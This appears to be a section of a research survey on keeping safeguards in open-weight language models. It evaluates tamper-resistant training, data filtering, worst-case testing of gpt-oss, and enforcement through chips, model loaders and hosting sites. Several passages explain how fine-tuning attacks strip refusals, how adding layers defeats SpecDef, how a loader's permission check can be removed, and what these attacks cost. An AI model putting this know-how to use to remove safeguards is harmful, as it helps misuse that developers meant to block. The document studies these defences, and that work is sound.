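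The TAR paper first tested the method on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, with 28 fine-tuning attacks. Most used 1,000 updates and some used 5,000. On multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, where guessing scores 25%, the protected model scored 24.0% before the attacks and 31.3% on average after them. A model protected by an earlier method, RMU, went from 31.2% to 57.7%. The paper reported that TAR withstood attacks of up to 5,000 updates on data not used in its training, but that two forms of parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains relatively few parameters, still defeated it.

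TAR was much less effective at preserving refusals. After five attacks, harmful test prompts succeeded 63.9% of the time on average, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary safety-tuned model. TAR also lowered the model's score on a conversation test from 8.1 to 6.3 before any attack.

Outside researchers then found that the longer-lasting results depended on details of the test. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi et al. (2025) found that TAR's resistance at 1,000 updates varied with the order of the attack's training examples. They warned that such defences are extremely difficult to evaluate, and that evaluations can easily make safeguards look more durable than they are.

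TAR's developers confirmed this and traced it to a software fault. Their test attacks had presented the training data only in orders already used in the simulated attacks, so the model had in effect been trained against the test attacks. They also found hazardous material in the data meant to preserve the model's general ability. After they corrected both problems, TAR consistently resisted attacks of up to 500 updates, but its resistance was unpredictable between 500 and 1,000. The revised paper claims resistance to "hundreds of steps".

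Other defences have also proved weaker than first reported. Casper and colleagues write that researchers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples, but the best defences last only several hundred updates when outsiders test them. Part of that gap may come from the different units, because one update usually processes several examples. At eight examples per update, for instance, 500 updates use 4,000 examples. The units do not explain TAR's drop from 5,000 to 500, because both figures count updates. Casper and colleagues also write that even an attack with thousands of updates may cost only tens of dollars.

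### Practising against longer attacks

Training TAR against longer simulated attacks made its protection last longer. In a comparison of simulated attacks of 8, 16, 32 and 64 updates, each increase delayed the point at which a real attack began to make progress. Training could also fix a specific weakness. One kind of attack had defeated an earlier version of TAR, raising the model's score on the hazardous questions to 58.7%. Adding a short version of that attack to the training reduced the score after the full attack to 29.7%.

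TAR runs a new simulation for every outer update, so long simulations take a lot of compute. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes PATCHER, which uses less compute by running one long attack, recording the total change it made to the weights, and reusing that record for many updates. The developer trains the model to behave safely both at its own weights *θ* and at *θ* + *δ*, where *δ* is the recorded change.

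The PATCHER paper also analyses mathematically why longer simulations help. When the simulated attack is shorter than the real one, training steers the model in slightly the wrong direction, and the paper's upper limit on this error grows with the difference in length. But the developer has to choose the simulation's length before release, and an attacker can then choose a longer attack.

In their main tests, on a small model with 1.5 billion weights, PATCHER's developers report that attacks succeeded 53% to 68% less often than against the next-best method. Those figures come from the most favourable of three sets of attack data. With the least favourable set, attacks succeeded 71.4%, 15.7% and 57.3% of the time on three benchmarks with PATCHER, compared with 76.1%, 25.2% and 71.1% with ordinary safety tuning. TAR did worse than ordinary safety tuning in every comparison, but PATCHER's developers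 had set it up themselves, on a much smaller model than TAR's creators used.

### Making harmful retraining destroy the model

A defence can also let the attacker's retraining proceed but make the result useless. The idea goes back to *Self-Destructing Models* (2022), which proposed training public models so that adapting them to a harmful task would take more computing power, data and talent, without affecting their intended uses. Later designs aim to make harmful retraining damage the model's general ability. DEP does something similar when it crashes a program that an attacker is trying to hijack.

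*A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) describes three such designs, including CTRAP and SDD. CTRAP simulates a harmful update and trains the resulting model to answer ordinary conversation with a fixed error symbol. SDD trains the model to answer harmful requests with fluent but irrelevant text, in the hope that retraining it to give relevant harmful answers will also disrupt its ability to follow instructions.

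SEAM acts on the direction of training itself. Let *h* be the direction in which changing the weights most quickly increases the model's errors on harmful answers, and *c* the corresponding direction for its errors on ordinary tasks. An attacker wants fewer errors on harmful answers, so each update moves the weights a small distance against *h*. If *s* is the size of the step, the errors on ordinary tasks change by approximately

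−*s* × (*h* · *c*)

The product *h* · *c* is positive when the two directions broadly agree and negative when they oppose. SEAM trains the model so that the product is negative and each harmful update increases the errors on ordinary tasks. For example, if *s* is 0.01 and *h* · *c* is −20, the measure of errors on ordinary tasks rises by 0.2. The formula is reliable only for small steps near the released weights, and the two directions may stop opposing each other as the attack continues.

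Zloczower and colleagues tested whether protection survives a longer attack. They applied six defences, including CTRAP and SDD but not SEAM or TAR, to each of four models with 7 or 8 billion weights. They then fine-tuned each defended model at three training speeds, making three passes through 9,000 harmful examples each time. In all 72 runs the model was more harmful at the end than at release, on average by 0.372 on a scale from 0 to 1. For one of the models, at the highest speed, all six defended versions finished within 0.013 of the undefended one.

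There were exceptions. One defence, VAA, kept harmfulness low throughout on one model, and in several runs the model became more harmful only as it lost general ability, which is the aim of a self-destructing defence. But Zloczower and colleagues deliberately used a simple attack, with the same data and training objective throughout, while a real attacker could change either in response to the defence. According to *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, safeguards built to resist retraining, including a self-destructing one, can also fail against tampering that needs no training.

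### TamperBench and other outside tests

Results from different studies are hard to compare because each research group uses its own attacks and measurements. Hossain and colleagues created TamperBench to standardize both. They applied nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models with up to about 8 billion weights. Two kinds imitated accidental damage from fine-tuning for harmless purposes, six retrained the model maliciously, and one interfered with the model's internal signals while it ran.

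For each combination of model and attack, the researchers kept the most harmful result within their 10% limit on lost ability, measured with the MMLU-Pro test. An automated grader rated answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on whether they complied and how specific and convincing they were.

Every model's worst-case score exceeded 0.74. Undefended models with 7 or 8 billion weights scored between 0.86 and 0.90. Size did not appear to help, since two models with 32 and 70 billion weights scored 0.88 and 0.93 in a smaller trial.

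Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct to which researchers had added defences they had invented. One of these defences, TAR, reduced the worst-case score by 0.12, but the model with TAR scored only about 18% on MMLU-Pro before any tampering, compared with 45% for the undefended model. Roughly 8 points of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from incorrect answers.

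The 10% limit applies to each model's own starting score, so an attacker who began with the TAR model would end up with a model that was harmful but not very knowledgeable. TAR may therefore reduce the real danger by more than the 0.12 figure indicates. But the lack of knowledge would also affect honest users.

Other defences offered worse trade-offs between safety and capability. Hossain and colleagues rebuilt seven of them and applied each to three models. Two defences cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores from 38–46% to 7–9%, yet average harmfulness after malicious attacks was still at least 0.70. Four others left average harmfulness within 0.04 of the undefended level on two of the models. The rebuilt TAR lowered it from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

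TamperBench measures refusals, which TAR was never strong on. *TAMPERTEST* (Dahlgren and Muhamed, 2026) instead tested hazardous biological knowledge, where TAR had reported its best results. It attacked eleven models for 500 updates, multiplied a safety score by a general-ability score at every 100th update, and combined the results over the attack. TAR came last, scoring 0.917 out of 1 for safety but only 0.144 for general ability.

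This way of scoring is somewhat unfair to TAR because it penalises a model for losing general ability under attack, which the defender would count as a success. TAR's developers also argue that keeping the model useful is the attacker's problem. That argument doesn't apply to the loss that Hossain and colleagues measured before any attack. TAR's safety score, near 92%, is also suspiciously high. The score is the share of hazardous questions the model gets wrong, and random guessing among four options would get only 75% wrong. The higher figure suggests that the model often failed to give a usable answer.

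In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati and colleagues counted how many updates it took to restore hazardous biological knowledge, defined as a score above 60%. At the slowest training speed, TAR still prevented this after about 500 updates. At the two fastest speeds, it failed after an average of 66, compared with 10 to 20 for an unprotected model. Tamper resistance depends on the fastest successful attack, so 66 is the relevant number. TAR is an improvement over no protection, but it would be of little practical use against someone who can run a few hundred updates.

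### A limit on slowing down retraining

Rosati and colleagues also concluded that a better-designed defence could slow retraining by any amount the developer wanted, but only until an attacker worked out what the developer had done.

Fine-tuning resembles walking downhill in steps. The more sharply the slope changes, the shorter the steps have to be, because a long step overshoots and may land somewhere worse. The rate at which the slope changes is called curvature, and if *L* is its maximum value, the standard choice for a safe step is about 1/*L*. A developer who could raise *L* without changing the model's answers would force an attacker to take either tiny steps that achieve nothing or long ones that wreck the model.

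Spectral deformation, or SpecDef, does this by making some weights much larger and others smaller to compensate. Suppose a simple model multiplies its input *x* first by 3 and then by 1, giving 3*x*. A developer can replace those weights with 3,000 and 0.001 without changing the output. But if training then adds 0.001 to the second weight, the output doubles to 6*x*, whereas the same change to the original model would have given 3.003*x*.

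SpecDef takes less than 15 seconds to apply to ten layers of a model with 20 billion weights, and it changed scores on standard tests by no more than about one percentage point. When Rosati and colleagues made it strong enough, attempts to retrain Llama-3.1-8B broke the model at every training speed they tried, usually within about ten updates. Training methods that take curvature into account also failed.

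The limit theorem concerns attackers who know about the defence. It makes three main assumptions:

- The network consists of layers of weights with fixed functions between them.
- Those functions do not greatly amplify the signals that pass through them, and neither do their rates of change.
- The inputs cannot be arbitrarily large.

Rosati and colleagues consider these assumptions standard, and extend the result to common modern designs under some further technical conditions. They first prove that, under these assumptions, a developer can raise curvature without limit while preserving the model's answers only through the layers' weights. They then prove that an attacker can reverse the effect by adding layers. If the network has *n* layers and *M* is the most that any layer can stretch a signal, the attacker can reduce *M* to its *k*-th root, *M*^(1/*k*), by adding at most (*k* − 1) × *n*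 layers.

The table shows what this means for two strengths of defence.

| *k* | Most layers added | Stretch left if *M* is 1 million | Stretch left if *M* is 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000,000 |
| 2 | *n* | 1,000 | 31,623 |
| 3 | 2*n* | 100 | 1,000 |
| 6 | 5*n* | 10 | 32 |

The attacker's work grows in proportion to *k*, while the defence shrinks much faster as *k* increases. If a developer squares *M*, say from a million to a trillion, the attacker only has to double *k*.

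Rosati and colleagues tried the attack on a small model with SpecDef in nearly every layer. They had to make the protected model four to ten times larger, depending on the strength of the defence. In the most demanding case, memory use rose from 1.63 to 9.30 gigabytes and the time per update rose from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds. An ordinary gaming computer could manage this. The same multiple would be a serious obstacle for a model the size of Kimi K3, unless the attacker had a large enough cluster.

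The theorem covers only methods that work by making retraining slow, so it does not show that tamper resistance is impossible. The claim that all such methods rely on curvature rests partly on a less formal argument, which may have missed other options. Rosati and colleagues considered two alternatives, trapping the training process in a bad position and moving the model further from the weights an attacker wants. They rejected the first because such traps are rare and escapable, and the second because a capable model already starts close to those weights.

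The theorem may also not apply to defences that do not depend on the speed of retraining. One candidate is a self-destructing model, which is meant to make the attacker's result useless however long retraining takes, though the 72 runs by Zloczower and colleagues are discouraging. Another is a model that never learned the hazardous material. Rosati and colleagues suggest looking into hardware attestation and encryption, which would control where a model can run or who can use it.

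### Accidents, attackers and honest users

These defences protect better against accidental loss of safeguards than against deliberate removal. Someone who fine-tunes a model for ordinary work has no reason to search for the fastest attack or to enlarge the network until a defence fails. TAR's developers showed that their protection could survive ordinary fine-tuning. They took a model with scrambled biological knowledge and fine-tuned it on economics texts. Its economics score rose from 59.7% to 64.7%, while its score on hazardous biology rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%.

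An honest user whose work is closer to the hazardous subject may have more trouble. According to TAR's developers, a fine-tuned model may perform poorly in general if any of the blocked material gets into the user's training data. A vaccine laboratory would run this risk more often than an economics department. SpecDef is more restrictive and blocks all retraining, harmless or not. A hospital using it could not accidentally remove its model's refusals through retraining, but it also couldn't teach the model any medicine. Rosati and colleagues hope that later versions will block only certain kinds of training.

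The loss of general ability would discourage adoption even if the protection worked. A developer who used TAR as Hossain and colleagues tested it would lose more than half of the model's score on a test of knowledge and reasoning, and customers compare such scores. Tuning a defence's settings may reduce this loss. In five of six cases that Hossain and colleagues tested, models lost less general ability with tuned settings than with the defaults, but the tuned defences still failed against full-strength attacks.

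Against accidents, developers also have the cheaper options of adding safety examples during fine-tuning or repairing the model afterwards.

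## Limiting what the model is able to do

A developer can avoid giving a model a dangerous ability instead of relying on safeguards to block its use. Someone who removes the model's refusals then gains little, because the weights don't contain the dangerous knowledge.

The equivalent in software is leaving a risky feature out of a program. For example, a browser without a script-compiling plug-in gives attackers no compiler to abuse, even if the user has switched DEP off. But people with a legitimate use for the plug-in must either do without it or install it and accept the risk.

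Leaving an ability out of a language model is harder than leaving a feature out of a program. A programmer can delete the files that contain the script compiler, but a model learns virology from documents scattered through an enormous collection, and even if the developer removes those documents, the model may learn some of the same things from related material. An attacker may also be able to teach the model what is missing, so the developer still has to ask how much retraining that would take, as with trained-in defences such as TAR.

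### Filtering hazardous biology out of the training data

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without hazardous biology. Their full filter has two stages:

1. Search every document for words on a blocklist, such as "pathogen", and keep any document that contains fewer than two of them. A language model compiled the list from about 24,000 documents on hazardous biology.
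2. Pass the remaining documents to a small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled examples, and discard those it rates as hazardous.

The word search takes little computation and cleared about 92% of the documents, so the classifier had to process only the rest. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train a model.

The strictest version skipped the classifier and discarded every document the word search caught. That was 8.4% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.4% in a shorter final phase that used higher-quality text. Much of this material was harmless. Adding the classifier in the final phase reduced the share discarded there to 5.0%.

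Each model had 6.9 billion weights and was trained on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). The researchers stopped training once the unfiltered model could correctly answer half the questions on a standard test of hazardous biology, where guessing scores 25%. The models were therefore weaker than other open-weight models of their size, and none had the additional training that turns a model into a chatbot.

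Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the same questions, so a model could do well without knowing any biology. O'Brien and colleagues dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version in which the model assessed each answer without seeing the others. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance.

Filtering did not appear to reduce overall performance in subjects other than biology, or on tests of common sense and reading comprehension. This is a large advantage over TAR, which made models less capable. O'Brien and colleagues caution that removing so much text may have effects that standard tests miss.

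### Resistance to 10,000 updates

The researchers then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of text about hazardous biology. The filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 updates, more than ten times as long as models with the best defences added after training. Harmless fine-tuning on encyclopedia articles did not restore the filtered models' hazardous knowledge, but it quickly defeated circuit breaking, a defence that scrambles a trained model's internal signals when it processes harmful text.

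O'Brien and colleagues suggest that defences added after training fail because they leave much of the knowledge in the model. Retraining only has to restore access to that knowledge, whereas a model trained on filtered data has to learn the subject.

They do not consider 10,000 updates a large number. Someone who can run 100 updates can run several thousand with the same equipment and skill, at little extra cost. Obtaining the text to train on may be a greater obstacle. The hazardous-biology documents and test questions cost their creators over $200,000, and O'Brien and colleagues estimate that an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars on good material and find experts to help. By contrast, Qi and colleagues needed only 100 harmful examples to undo a model's refusals.

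That estimate is uncertain because the researchers did not study how the quality of the text affects an attack. Material for building a real weapon might be harder to obtain than the relatively harmless documents in their experiments. But an attacker would need to collect it only once and could then use it on other models or share it.

### Supplied text and general attitudes

A filtered model can still use hazardous information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered many of them correctly when the request included the relevant summary. A model connected to a search engine could find such text itself.

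O'Brien and colleagues themselves raise the objection that anyone who can find the text can also read it, so the model adds little. The objection is weaker for a reader who does not understand the text, because a model could explain it and, as Hadley notes, correct the reader's mistakes.

Circuit breaking made the models worse at using supplied text, and combining it with filtering gave better overall protection than either alone. But no version withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

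Filtering seems to work for scientific knowledge but not for attitudes, such as a willingness to insult people or to help with a crime. Other researchers filtered toxic and harmful text out of training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to trick into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues tested some of those models, which did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones.

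Their tentative explanation is that detailed scientific facts come from a small share of documents, so removing those documents removes the facts. A model does not need precise knowledge to be abusive or compliant, and it may need to have seen bad behaviour to avoid it. If this is right, filtering could reduce help with biological weapons but would do little about fraud, which mostly requires ordinary persuasive writing. Developers would still need refusals to prevent help with fraud, and users could still remove those refusals.

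The researchers also tried teaching the models false biology, hoping this would be harder to undo than ignorance. It made relearning slightly slower but often raised the filtered models' scores on the hazardous questions. They suspect that the false documents made the models familiar enough with the subject to help them guess.

### How an equivalent rewrite changes the result

Rosati and colleagues challenged the Deep Ignorance result in October 2026. They tested the effect of converting weights to an equivalent form, using two of the Deep Ignorance models. Conversion let the model trained on filtered data catch up with the one trained on unfiltered data on the questions used to retrain it.

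They also did the reverse and converted the unfiltered model to a form that learns more slowly. The table shows how many updates each model typically needed to answer 60% of the training questions correctly, and its score on other hazardous questions after 293 updates.

| Model | Updates to reach 60% | Final score on other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 125 | 60.0% |
| Unfiltered, converted to learn slowly | 225 | 42.7% |
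| Filtered | 150 | 45.3% |
| Filtered, converted to learn quickly | 125 | 54.0% |

The slowed unfiltered model looked more tamper-resistant than the original filtered one, even though it had trained on all the hazardous text. The number of updates a model withstands therefore depends partly on how its weights are arranged, an effect SpecDef also relies on.

Rosati and colleagues also used a very simple model to prove that ignorance on release cannot guarantee slow relearning. The model multiplies its input *x*, which is either 1 or −1, by a single weight *a*. The task is to return *x*. On release *a* is 0, so the output is always 0 and reveals nothing about the right answer. Its error is

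½ × (*a* − 1)²

When *a* is 0, the slope of this error is −1, so a training step of size 1 raises *a* to 1 and makes the model perfect after a single update. The model had no information about the answer on release, but its structure was already well suited to learning the answer. A language model that has learned ordinary biology may also be well prepared to learn the hazardous part.

The proof rules out a general guarantee based only on what the model knows at release. It doesn't imply that real filtered models relearn in one update, since the example makes the task as easy as possible. Rosati and colleagues say that filtering may still slow an attack in practice, but they also suggest it may have little or no effect once testers allow for conversion.

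Their experiment does not settle which is closer to the truth. It stopped after 293 updates, compared with 10,000 in *Deep Ignorance*, and used only three runs of each attack. High scores on the training questions may also reflect memorised answers. On questions not used in training, conversion reduced the filtered model's disadvantage from about 15 percentage points to 6, leaving a gap only slightly larger than the variation between runs. Filtering therefore lost most of its measured advantage in this short attack, and it is still unclear whether it holds up better in a longer one.

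### Kimi K3.1 Pro and partial removal

Moonshot AI tried to limit the hacking ability of a much larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it published in early November 2026. According to the company's account, summarised in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the model was getting better at hacking as training continued, partly because of security-related text in its general data and partly because of security tasks in later training. Moonshot removed both from the training of the version it planned to release and kept the general coding tasks.

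Moonshot then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of an attacker's choosing. Exploit mitigations, the kind of protection that includes DEP and ASLR, were on. Most of the scores below are from Constantin (2026), *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, and the GLM-5.3 score is from IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*.

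| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (the predecessor) | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained with the security material | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 57.1% |

Removing the material doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19.0% of tasks. But it prevented only about a sixth of the improvement over the model's predecessor, Kimi K3, and the released model still succeeded more than twice as often as Kimi K3.

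The effect was probably so small for two reasons. First, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, so it inherited whatever K3 already knew about hacking, whereas O'Brien and colleagues filtered from the start. Second, hacking overlaps heavily with ordinary programming, since a programmer who repairs a flaw has to understand it almost as well as an attacker does. Hazardous virology may be easier to separate from the rest of a model's knowledge.

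OpenAI had a similar experience with biology. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that the company roughly halved several sets of biology-related data when it trained gpt-oss. The paper compares gpt-oss with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability trained on the full amount, and finds no substantial difference in biology. Many facts appear in more than one document, so the remaining half may have been enough to learn most of them.

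Moonshot's stated aim, a modest one, was to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. It seems to have succeeded. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 74.7 on a public hacking benchmark, while three leading closed models scored between 83 and 100, according to IT之家. DeepSeek's open-weight model also did better than Kimi on Moonshot's own test.

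These scores compare the two versions of Kimi K3.1 Pro before any tampering, so they do not measure how quickly retraining could restore the missing ability. The reduction also affects defenders. Moonshot argues that open-weight models help organisations inspect old software that gets little attention, which requires some of the same skills. A defender can try rephrasing a request that the model needlessly refuses, but this does not help if the model lacks the ability.

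### What a barrier of $10,000 would require

O'Brien and colleagues' longest attack used two chips for 17 hours, or 34 chip-hours. At a rental price of about $6 per chip-hour, the computing cost was roughly $200.

This is only a rough guide to the cost of undoing the filtering. Training that cost $200 had not fully undone it, so that attack would have had to continue for longer, and the $200 does not include the cost of finding suitable text. But conversion might make a cheaper attack possible.

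The cost will probably fall after release. The research group Epoch AI estimates that hardware delivers about 1.4 times as much computing power per dollar each year, and that better training methods reduce the computation needed for a given level of performance about threefold each year. Together, these make training a model to a given level of performance about 4.2 times cheaper each year.

Suppose a developer wants removal to cost at least *B* dollars for *t* years. If costs fall by a factor of *r* each year, removal must cost at least

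*B* × *r*ᵗ

on the day of release. The table applies this to a barrier of $10,000 that has to last three years.

| Annual fall in cost | Total fall over three years | Cost needed on release day | Multiple of $200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 2.7 times | About $27,000 | 137 |
| 4.2 times | 74 times | About $741,000 | About 3,700 |

Even if only hardware improves, undoing filtering would have to cost more than 100 times as much as in this estimate. If removing a safeguard costs $100,000 on release day, the cost would fall below $10,000 after almost seven years at the slower rate and after 19 months at the faster one.

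The faster rate may be too pessimistic for the developer. It comes mainly from better ways of training new models, and an attacker retraining an old model may not be able to use all of them. But a rate based on hardware alone is probably too optimistic, since methods such as conversion also make retraining faster.

Larger models might be more expensive to attack because each update takes more computation. If the number of updates stayed the same and the cost of each grew in proportion to the number of weights, the $200 attack would cost about $20,000 on a model with 700 billion weights. That is close to the $27,000 needed at the slower rate, but far below $741,000.

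An attacker might need fewer updates for a larger model, however, because larger models often learn more from each example. Many of them also use only some of their weights for each token. According to IT之家, Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion weights but uses about 104 billion at a time. The same attack might therefore cost closer to $3,000 than the $81,000 its full size would suggest. O'Brien and colleagues list the effect of model size as a question for future research.

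A $10,000 cost to remove the safeguard is unlikely to deter someone already prepared to pay for a laboratory and materials. It would be more useful against people with little money, provided that nobody who could afford to remove it published the modified model.

### Why the cost of training from scratch is a ceiling

An attacker has no reason to spend more on removing a safeguard than it would cost to train an equivalent model without one. The cost of training from scratch therefore limits how much protection any safeguard can give.

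That limit also falls over time. If a model costs $10 million to train today, training an equivalent will cost less than $10,000 after about five years at the faster rate, or about 20 years at the slower one. By then, even a perfect safeguard on the original would be a barrier of less than $10,000.

The effective ceiling on an attacker's costs is probably lower. A lot of the text used to train a general model covers subjects that don't interest the attacker, who may be able to get the one ability they want from a smaller, cheaper model. They may also find another open-weight model with the same ability and weaker safeguards, and then they would pay only to download and run it. Someone who wants help with hacking can use DeepSeek's model instead of trying to restore the material that Moonshot removed.

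Limiting a model's abilities is most valuable when the model would otherwise be the best one available for a harmful task. It prevents little misuse if a similar model already exists without the limit. OpenAI used the same reasoning when it decided to release gpt-oss.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

A developer that isn't confident its safeguards will stay in place can evaluate a model as if they had already been removed. OpenAI did this before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. The software equivalent would be to turn off DEP and ASLR and assess how much damage an attacker could do through a program's remaining flaws.

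Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, who could retrain gpt-oss extensively but could not build an equivalent model from scratch. An attacker who could build one would have little need to remove the safeguards from gpt-oss.

They first trained the model to comply with harmful requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero without any loss of general ability. They then tried to make separate versions as capable as possible in biology and in hacking. They went beyond removing safeguards because an attacker can also teach a model new skills.

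The researchers compared the results with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it meaningfully helps novices create known biological threats.

The biology version improved substantially, partly because it no longer refused and had learned to use a web browser better. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. SecureBio, an outside organisation, ran four more tests, and the model did about as well as o3 on average.

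Retraining made little difference to the model's hacking ability. The original gpt-oss had never refused the hacking tests, so removing its refusals gained nothing, and the retrained model still scored below o3. Neither model could carry out multi-step attacks on simulated networks without hints.

Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per task to solve 75% of the hardest hacking puzzles. They thought needing so many attempts would probably deter someone who wanted to avoid detection on a live system. But a well-funded attacker looking for flaws in a private copy of some software could make that many attempts.

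OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers concluded that the retrained model did not reach the High level in either field. OpenAI also found that another open-weight model already scored the same as gpt-oss or close to it on most of the biology tests, and it decided to publish the weights.

This kind of test addresses the main objection to relying on refusals, because the decision to release no longer depends on how many people will remove them. The decision still depends on how well the testers imitate an attacker. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data were limited and their tools fairly simple. They also did not restore the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out, though doing so might have made the model more dangerous. Attackers can also use methods invented after the test.

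Wallace and colleagues retrained gpt-oss but not the other open-weight models they compared it with, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could do with those models. If so, the comparison overstates how much gpt-oss adds to what attackers can already do, and the case for releasing it is stronger than the comparison suggests.

A more serious weakness of comparing each release with existing models, which Wallace and colleagues also point out, is that small increases add up. If every new open-weight model scores three points higher than the last on a test of dangerous ability, no single release looks important, but ten of them raise the best available score by 30 points. A developer therefore also needs a limit that stays the same when other companies publish more capable models.

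Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open-weight models might eventually reach the High level. A developer whose model exceeds such a limit can try to reduce the model's ability or keep the weights private. According to Ding and Anderson in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, Tencent reduced the hacking ability of its Hy4 model before release, and Alibaba launched its latest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights.

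## Enforcement by hardware, hosts and software

A developer that keeps a model's weights private also controls the computers that run it. Once the developer publishes the weights, any outside enforcement has to come from whoever supplies the software, the download, the hosting or the chips. If one of these suppliers could enforce safeguards, it might be able to stop a copy whose safeguards have already been removed from running on other people's machines, which tamper resistance cannot do.

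### Locks that bind a device's owner

Some computers already restrict what software their owners can run. Microsoft's *Windows 11 and Secure Boot* describes Secure Boot as a feature that lets only trusted, digitally signed software run while a PC starts up. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce, and it no longer matches if anyone alters the signed file.

Secure Boot also protects DEP. According to The Windows Club's *The value is protected by Secure Boot policy and cannot be modified*, people who try to turn DEP off through Windows' boot settings can get an error saying that Secure Boot protects the setting. But Microsoft's *Disabling Secure Boot* says that owners can usually turn Secure Boot off in the PC's firmware menus, for instance to install Linux or an incompatible graphics card. They can then change the DEP setting. Secure Boot makes it harder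 for malicious software to weaken DEP and may discourage owners from doing so, but on most PCs it does not stop a determined owner.

An iPhone's lock is stricter, because Apple gives the owner no such menu and the phone runs only software that Apple's signing system allows. A commenter on the forum post *What If We Enforced AI Model Safety At the Level Of GPUs?* says that nobody has published a way around the lock on a recent iPhone with up-to-date software, although anyone who did would win a lot of glory. If that is right, a company that designs both the chip and the operating system can stop owners from bypassing its lock for years.

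Attestation reports which software a machine is running but doesn't block any of it. A chip signs the report and sends it to another party, who decides whether to deal with that machine. A bank could use such a report to turn away phones with an altered operating system. The bank can enforce this because customers want its services, but nobody has similar power over someone who runs a model with its safeguards removed on a disconnected home computer.

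A device that runs only approved AI models could block all others, including copies already in circulation. Locking a model to approved devices restricts only that model, so people can still run any other.

### Programs that run models

A downloaded model is a file of numbers that a separate program has to load and run. That program is in the same position as Android's loader, which began refusing to load unprotected programs. A few such programs probably account for much of the use of modified models on home computers. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* found that at least 53.5% of the repositories it studied held files in a format made for one open-source project's software. The project's developers could make that software check for a signature before loading a model.

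*OML* (Cheng, Contente and colleagues, 2024) describes a simple check that runs the model if the user has valid permission and otherwise returns nothing. Because the source code is public, anyone who can read code can find the check, remove it and recover the original model. Unlike most Android users, who had no reason to replace the loader on their phones, the people this check is meant to stop have a reason to remove it, and one of them could publish the altered program for the rest.

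It is also unclear what the program should check, since a model's file has no flag for refusal. The forum post suggests approving only models that nobody has changed since release, which a signature can establish. That would also block a hospital's harmless fine-tuned model, so the post proposes applying the rule only to the most capable models. It compares the scheme to the certificates websites use to show that they encrypt data, but concedes that experts know how to check encryption and not how to certify a model as safe.

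These programs may be better suited to providing safeguards by default than to enforcing them. A program could load a safety filter with every model unless the user turned it off, as Windows does with DEP under the OptOut policy. Users would no longer have to find and install a wrapper. An attacker would switch the filter off, but many businesses and hobbyists would probably leave it on.

### Model-sharing sites

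Hugging Face can delete a model from its site or close the account that published it. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* found modified models on 1,303 accounts, but the top five accounted for 60.6% of the 43.1 million recorded downloads, and the top twenty for 85.8%.

Closing twenty accounts would therefore have a large immediate effect, but it might not last. Anyone with a copy of a model can publish it from a new account or on another site. If a closed account had only converted other people's models, the originals would still be available for someone else to convert. GitHub and ModelScope, a Chinese site, also host models, although far fewer people get them there. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* notes that the Chinese government regulates access to uncensored models on ModelScope.

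Casper and colleagues write that sites such as Hugging Face can struggle to identify models that break their rules, and that testing thousands of models takes a lot of computing power. A ban would also give people who modify models a reason to drop the "uncensored" label, which now makes many of these models easy to find.

Some sites can require people to log in or request access before they download a model. But people who upload their own copies do not have to impose the same condition, and the original developer then no longer has a complete list of who downloaded the weights.

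Removal would still make stripped models less convenient, for legitimate researchers as well as for people who would misuse them.

### Hosts and cloud companies

A host can screen requests, close accounts and decline to offer stripped models, though few hosts seem to offer them anyway. Hosts have the most power over users of very large models such as Kimi K3, which few people have the hardware to run themselves. But the most common size among the modified models in *Uncensored AI in the Wild* was about 8.1 billion weights. A model of that size takes up roughly 16 gigabytes and fits on a good gaming graphics card.

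Some hosts deliberately give up the ability to read customers' requests. The commenter on the forum post describes companies that use attestation on Nvidia's chips to prove this to their customers. Such a host could run an automatic filter inside the protected part of the chip, but its staff could not investigate a suspicious customer by reading that customer's requests.

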